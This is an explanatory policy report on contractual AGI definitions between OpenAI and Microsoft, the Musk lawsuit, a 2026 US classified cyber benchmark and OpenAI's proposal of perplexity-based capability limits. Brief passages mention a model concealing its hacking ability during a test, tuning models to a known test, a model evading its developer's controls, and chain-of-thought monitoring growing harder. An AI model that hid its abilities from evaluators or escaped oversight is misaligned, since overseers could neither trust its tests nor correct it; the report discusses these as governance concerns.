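OpenAI's summary uses three triggers. Microsoft's exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* AGI, and a limit on Microsoft's own AGI work lasted until someone *declared* it. Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before then, its models would be subject to undisclosed compute thresholds, set well above the size of the leading systems at the time. If OpenAI declared AGI in March and the panel agreed in September, the compute limit would apparently end in March and the revenue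 share in September, while the exclusivity might end on either date. The full contract may have resolved this, but the companies did not publish it.

The companies also did not publish the definition that the panel would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the October terms still held, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. If the definition was still the profit test, the panel would have needed financial expertise more than expertise in AI.

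Two months later, the companies seem to have dropped the clause. Under the amendment OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft's license to models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* puts that share at 20% of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure.

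| Version | Who decided | Test | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | One system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Whether Microsoft's license covered the system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by a panel | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods |
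| April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently none | Fixed dates and a cap replace the AGI test for the main terms |

The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, so Willison infers the end of the clause from the phrase about technology progress. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) goes further, reporting that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. This is very likely right about licensing and revenue, but less certain for the research methods, because the announcement does not cover them and the October terms tied them to the panel's decision. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that the companies had revised the partnership again, but the main change it describes, the loss of exclusivity, was already in the April terms.

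### A system that does only office work

A system could outperform people at 90% of the work that employees can do remotely by computer, yet be unable to lift a box or repair a pipe. Whether that system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" depends on how one measures work.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who work equal hours. Thirty-five do remote office work and earn $120,000 each, and the other 65 earn $50,000 each. Total wages are $7.45 million, of which $4.2 million goes to the office workers.

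| Measure | Calculation | Share of work | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.9 × 35 ÷ 100 | 31.5% | No |
| Wages | 0.9 × $4.2 million ÷ $7.45 million | 50.7% | Yes |
| Wages, after office pay falls by half | 0.9 × $2.1 million ÷ $5.35 million | 35.3% | No |

The words "economically valuable" support measuring work by wages rather than hours, since wages are a rough measure of what work is worth. But the last row shows that if the system makes office work cheap, that work becomes a smaller part of the economy's value, and the system stops meeting the wage-based definition. The drafters could have avoided this by fixing a reference year, as Anthropic did when it chose the AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel-weapons threshold.

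Microsoft could also dispute other words in the definition. "Humans" might mean average workers or the best ones, and a system may not be "highly autonomous" if someone has to check its work every day.

Small changes in the wording of the definition would change whether a system counts as AGI. Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, a word that is not in the Charter. With that word, the office system would probably qualify, because its inability to repair a pipe would no longer count against it. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* describes a Google DeepMind paper that likewise defines general ability by a wide range of "non-physical tasks". Under the profit test, physical work would matter only if OpenAI needed it to make $100 billion.

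### How a court might have read the clause

A court starts with the contract's own definition, even if it differs from ordinary usage. If the parties agreed that AGI meant a certain level of profit, neither could avoid that definition by objecting that profit is not intelligence. Parties can also give legal effect to a term they dislike, so it would not matter that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the October agreement, as The Decoder noted. But they could still dispute the meaning of words in the definition, such as "most" and "outperforms".

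American states differ on when a court may look at outside evidence of what the parties meant. New York courts generally refuse if the written agreement is complete and clear, as in *W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri* (1990). California courts follow *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968) and consider such evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning a party proposes.

In a dispute over the office system, Microsoft's best outside evidence would probably be the 2019 announcement of the partnership, in which OpenAI described an AGI as able to master a field "to the world-expert level", and to master more fields than any one human. A system somewhat better than the average accountant or paralegal would fall well short of that. OpenAI could answer that the announcement was publicity and that the parties signed a contract with a different definition. Both arguments are reasonable,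 but OpenAI's is stronger, because the parties could have put the world-expert standard in the contract and did not.

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Later remarks like this show what the speaker thought at the time, and would be weaker evidence of what the companies agreed in 2019 than how they acted under the contract. For example, both companies treated GPT-4 as a licensed model for years, which suggests that neither thought it was AGI.

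If the definition's meaning remained in doubt, Microsoft could ask the court to interpret it against OpenAI, whose Charter supplied it. Courts usually treat this rule as a last resort and are reluctant to apply it to contracts that large companies negotiated through their own lawyers. The case for applying it is stronger with a safety framework, which a developer writes alone.

The contract gave OpenAI's board the power to declare AGI, even though that decision affected Microsoft's rights. Courts generally require a party to use such discretion honestly and not arbitrarily. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a student's SAT score had risen by 410 points, and the testing company suspected that someone else had taken the test for him. New York's highest court held that the company could make its own judgment about the score but had breached its contract by not considering the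 evidence he submitted.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI over Microsoft's objections if it had honestly weighed the evidence. It could not have ignored tests that the system failed, or made a declaration it did not believe in order to stop paying Microsoft. A declaration that was both defensible and very profitable would be harder to judge, and a court would look at how the board decided, including whether it consulted experts and whether it acted just before a large payment was due. The duty of good faith does not normally override a right that the contract expressly grants.

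Verification by a panel would have made most of these arguments less important, because courts usually accept the decision of an expert both parties agreed to use, unless there was fraud, bad faith or an obvious mistake. The parties would then have had more reason to dispute who sat on the panel.

### Renegotiating instead of suing

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute almost inevitable, given how opaque the agreement was and how much money was involved. The companies renegotiated instead, and no court interpreted the clause.

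Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every possible future. The parties expect to renegotiate once they know more, and the existing wording affects how well each side does, so a vague definition can be valuable to the party that controls it. For example, if Microsoft believed there was a 10% chance that a court would uphold a declaration of AGI costing it $100 billion, its expected loss would be $10 billion. Microsoft should then be willing to give up something worth nearly that much to remove the clause, even if it was confident of winning.

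OpenAI also needed Microsoft's cooperation. In October 2025 Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and obtained rights to models developed after AGI. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud prompted new talks because Microsoft feared the plan could breach their agreement. Under the new terms, OpenAI could use any cloud provider, and Microsoft got revenue payments that OpenAI could not end by declaring AGI.

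Legal doctrines that excuse a party after an unforeseen event would probably not have helped either company, because both had foreseen AGI and written a clause about it. They could not foresee that progress would be gradual enough to make the date of its arrival hard to identify. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used to expect a "discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Fixed dates such as 2030 and 2032 work better in a contract for technology that advances gradually, but they provide no protection if a system becomes dangerous earlier.

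### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, asked a court to apply the definition before the companies had applied it themselves. His first complaint in 2024, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, alleged that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside the exclusive license that Microsoft had received in September 2020. He relied on a statement by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

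That evidence was weak, because an incomplete version of something does not normally meet its definition, and GPT-4 did not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a later complaint, excerpted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, Musk extended the claim to GPT-4o and OpenAI's "next generation" language models and asked the court to declare the whole license void. OpenAI denied that its models were AGI.

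Musk was also not a party to the license, and courts usually let only the parties, or people they meant to benefit, enforce a contract. He had no contract of his own to rely on either. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged this under questioning at trial.

The trial began on April 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced the amended agreement. It centered on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn’t a technical case" and, according to The Information, barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

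On May 18 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jury did not decide what AGI meant or whether any OpenAI model had reached it. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal court will probably consider only a narrow legal question, such as when he should have realized that OpenAI had changed, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The most useful result of the case for understanding the meaning of AGI was the publication of the 2019 contract.

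### The promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, which is separate from the Microsoft contract, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This is meant to avoid a late race that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

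A rival can meet this trigger while still being more likely than not to fail in any given year. If its chance of success is 30% a year, the chance over two years is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^2 = 51%

The Charter does not specify who estimates the rival's chances, and the estimate depends on what counts as AGI. A forecaster might give a rival a 60% chance of building the office system within two years, but only a 20% chance of building one that can also do most physical work. The rival must also come close to building AGI "before we do". If OpenAI gave the rival a 55% chance and itself 70%, it could argue that the promise did not apply because the rival was not ahead. Developers keep their best models secret and tend to be optimistic about their own work, so OpenAI might never conclude that it was behind.

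Anthropic's announcement that it met its threshold for accelerating AI research is not enough to make it a candidate, because that threshold concerns the pace of progress and does not imply any particular chance of AGI within two years. OpenAI would also have to accept that Anthropic was value-aligned, a term the Charter does not define.

Even a rival that met every condition probably could not enforce the promise. The Charter is a public statement of principles, not an agreement with a competitor, and it leaves the terms of any assistance to future negotiation. Two leading developers that agreed to stop competing might also face antitrust objections.

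OpenAI may be moving away from its promise to stop competing. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on AGI. A blog post, *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), counts two mentions of AGI in them, compared with 12 in the Charter, and finds that they omit the promise. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with its definition of AGI and the promise intact, so the new principles do not clearly replace it.

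## Shared capability measures: the classified US benchmark and OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each write their own capability thresholds, so a model that one company rates as dangerous at hacking might fall below another company's threshold. A test that applied to every developer would remove that problem. In 2026 the US government built a classified one for hacking ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another based on how well a model predicts text.

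### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Mondaq (2026) attributes it to the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models." It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model qualifies, but does not itself define the term or give a compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

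The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. Officials must "determine the threshold", and the order assigns "such a determination" to the director, which most naturally means that the director sets the threshold. Developers can separately ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. Mondaq reads the order as giving the director the final say on individual models too. In practice the director probably does have that say, since few people outside the NSA could apply a secret test.

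A developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The period is counted back from the release to partners, so if a developer plans to give a model to partners on June 1 and to the public on July 15, the government could have it from May 2, 74 days before the public. The order does not specify how to count the period if a developer releases a model straight to the public.

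Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory license. But Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

The test also covers only hacking ability, so a model that could design a new pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Biden's order had a separate threshold for biology models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sees the new order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

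### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. Publishing them would also help attackers if the tests use flaws that software makers have not yet fixed. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework is useful for giving the government early knowledge of what new models can do. This knowledge could help the government carry out cyberattacks as well as defend against them, so it would want to keep the results private.

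These reasons apply much less to the threshold than to the questions. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long set public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public compute or capability screen so that developers know whether to expect a review. A developer might then build a model that falls just below the threshold, but if the threshold measured capability, the model would at least be less capable at hacking, unless it concealed its ability during the test.

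In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a rule for the NSA, which knows the test and the cutoff score, but closer to a standard for everyone else, who must guess how the agency will judge a model.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by asking about a model during development, although its abilities may change before they finish it. This option is more useful to large companies, because a developer that has asked about five models has a rough idea of where the threshold is and a new competitor does not.

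Outsiders also can't tell whether the threshold has moved. Suppose the NSA covers models that solve 70 of 100 hacking tasks in August and raises the figure to 85 in December. A model that solves 80 would be covered in August but not in December. The agency could get a similar result by keeping the figure at 70 and replacing some easy tasks with hard ones. The 2026 order does not require the NSA to announce such changes, whereas manufacturers and critics could see each change when the Clinton administration raised the supercomputer threshold in the 1990s.

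Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. If the NSA covered one company's model but not a competitor's equally capable one, the companies might not find out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let it act against companies in conflict with the administration. The concern is plausible because the Department of Defense had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision Anthropic challenged in court.

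### The framework from June to December

The government was already influencing releases before it finished the framework. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In her account, the process then had no published criteria, no defined timelines and no legal basis beyond government pressure. The shutdown suggests that developers are less free to decline than they appear, because the government can use compulsory powers under other laws.

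On August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics either.

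Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. If so, the framework contains limits that are not in the order. A foreign or inexpensive model could be exempt even if it were as good at hacking as a covered model.

The article also argues that the government is probably not hiding much, because AI testing is about as immature as aviation safety was in the 1920s. Such immaturity would be a reason for more openness, since outside researchers cannot correct tests they haven't seen.

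*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. The White House had still not released it that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without a published threshold, outsiders have been unable to check how consistently the government has applied it since.

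### What the White House accord covers

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The quoted text describes duties for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" but does not define a frontier model.

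This gap matters less for the signatories than the vague wording of the 2023 commitments did. Each company promises to monitor "its models", which apparently includes those that are not at the frontier, so OpenAI would have found it harder to exclude GPT-4.1 from the accord than from the earlier commitments. The signatories suggest that it may make sense for Congress to enact the accord's terms as the technology evolves. A definition would then be essential, because the law would bind companies that had not signed.

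Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a single method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards. A separate executive order issued the same day told officials to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by November 28. Although the new term sounds like a very high capability threshold, if it simply replaces the old one it will cover spam filters as well as GPT-6 Astra, and will not help to identify the models that need testing.

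### How perplexity works

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a public measure on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually appeared. If the model gave them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its cross-entropy is

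H = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and its perplexity is e^H. For a model that gives probability 0.5 to every correct token,

H = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693

and the perplexity is e^0.693 = 2. The model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time. Confident mistakes are expensive. A model that gives 0.9 to one correct token and 0.1 to the next also averages 0.5, but its perplexity is 1 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.1), or about 3.3.

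OpenAI reports cross-entropy, also called log-perplexity, and lower values are better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarizes the abilities OpenAI associates with each value. The table converts the values to perplexity, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Associated ability |
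|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences add up over a long text. Over 100 tokens, the recent model assigns the correct sequence about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does (e^(0.15 × 100)).

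### The proposed limit

Pachocki argues that methods such as prompting and reasoning training mostly draw on intelligence a model gained by learning to predict its training data. New abilities have emerged as the score fell, though it was not obvious in advance which ones would. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

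The best argument for a perplexity threshold is that a general measure could require caution before a new kind of danger appears. OpenAI's High and Critical levels cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software inspect a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow. He considers the proposal urgent because AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and he thinks monitoring is unlikely to improve as fast.

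PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that OpenAI's chief scientist did not set a first limit or a date. The proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Developers could therefore agree to the proposal without agreeing on when anyone has to stop.

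A perplexity limit would still have advantages over a compute threshold. Perplexity measures prediction error directly, while compute correlates with error only imperfectly, as Heim and Koessler acknowledged. A model that reaches 0.7 would count the same whether its developer used 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because more efficient use of compute accounts for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

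Another advantage is that a developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during pre-training, rather than waiting to test a finished model for dangerous abilities. If the limit were 0.7, the developer could stop a run at 0.71.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score might have exempted GPT-5.2, despite OpenAI's advances in reasoning since then.

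A perplexity threshold therefore accounts for more efficient pre-training, which compute thresholds miss, but not for gains from post-training. A developer could exploit this by stopping pre-training at 0.71 and spending the rest of its budget on reasoning. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow a second test to cover such models, but he does not specify one.

Companies are also hard to compare fairly. OpenAI's figures come from a snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained mainly on biology papers might score poorly on this code and still have dangerous biological skills. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different training and evaluation data, but believes they can find ways to compare their models if they agree to be transparent.

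Models can also get different scores for equally good predictions, because their tokenizers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total cross-entropy of 800 on a file of 4,000 bytes. If one model's tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 800, their scores are

800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8 and 800 ÷ 800 = 1.0

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests comparing bits per byte instead. This measure uses the size of the file, so both models would get

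800 ÷ (4,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case. A test for the whole industry would need new data. As with the classified benchmark, developers could train on the data if it were public, and outsiders could not check the scores if it were secret. An independent body could hold the data and run the test, but developers would have to give it access to their unreleased models.

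A limit of 0.7 would also change meaning if developers changed the evaluation dataset. The Vanguard USA (2026) describes OpenAI's figures as scores on its "current" main evaluation dataset. An agreement would have to require a fixed dataset or include a way to convert old scores into new ones. Otherwise, developers could loosen the limit without changing the number by switching to text that is harder to predict.

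Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Some of the text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not reach zero. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same step removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller drops in the score to mean larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits might allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

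The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the published curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data and may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. He also questions how much of the breakthrough in mathematics at 0.76 came from better prediction, since models were improving in other ways over the same period. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS say that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

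Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless calls perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits. Mowshowitz also wants other developers to publish their scores, even if nobody can compare them across companies at first, because changes within one company's series of models are still informative. The evidence better supports using perplexity as an early sign that a developer's next model may be unusually capable than using it to set one legal limit for all developers.

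### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals in late November

In a post later in November, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. The company wants progress past a series of capability thresholds to depend on adequate safeguards. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI says monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

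OpenAI also wants evolving limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people", which makes human ability the reference instead of the best current models. Perplexity is hard to apply here because OpenAI gives no human score, and people don't normally show their intelligence by assigning probabilities to the next token of a computer program. Someone would still have to decide which score counts as too far ahead of people.

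According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named a concrete alternative metric. He thinks securities law may prevent the company from publishing its perplexity scores before December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

On November 30, Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of federal legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes five rules. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and independent evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.

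The other two rules depend most directly on capability thresholds. Under the first, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with increased capabilities to improve future models. Under the second, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. InfoCom reports no figure for either threshold. Congress or an agency would have to decide how large an increase starts the waiting period and which capabilities have limits.

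Anthropic had used casualty and damage thresholds in a confidential draft bill that it pitched to lawmakers in October. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it would have to result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds to define the catastrophic risks that developers must manage, not to decide when the state can block a model.

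These figures specify the size of the harm but not its probability. If a model had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that killed 1,000 people, the harm would be far above the threshold, but officials would still have to decide whether a 1% chance was an "imminent" risk. The November outline could let the government act earlier, because a model can become too capable for its safeguards well before any disaster is imminent. However, it gives developers less idea of when the government would act.

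Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, wants an outright ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban would also need a test to identify these models before people lose control of them. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but it was still unclear in early December what form their work on AI would take, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
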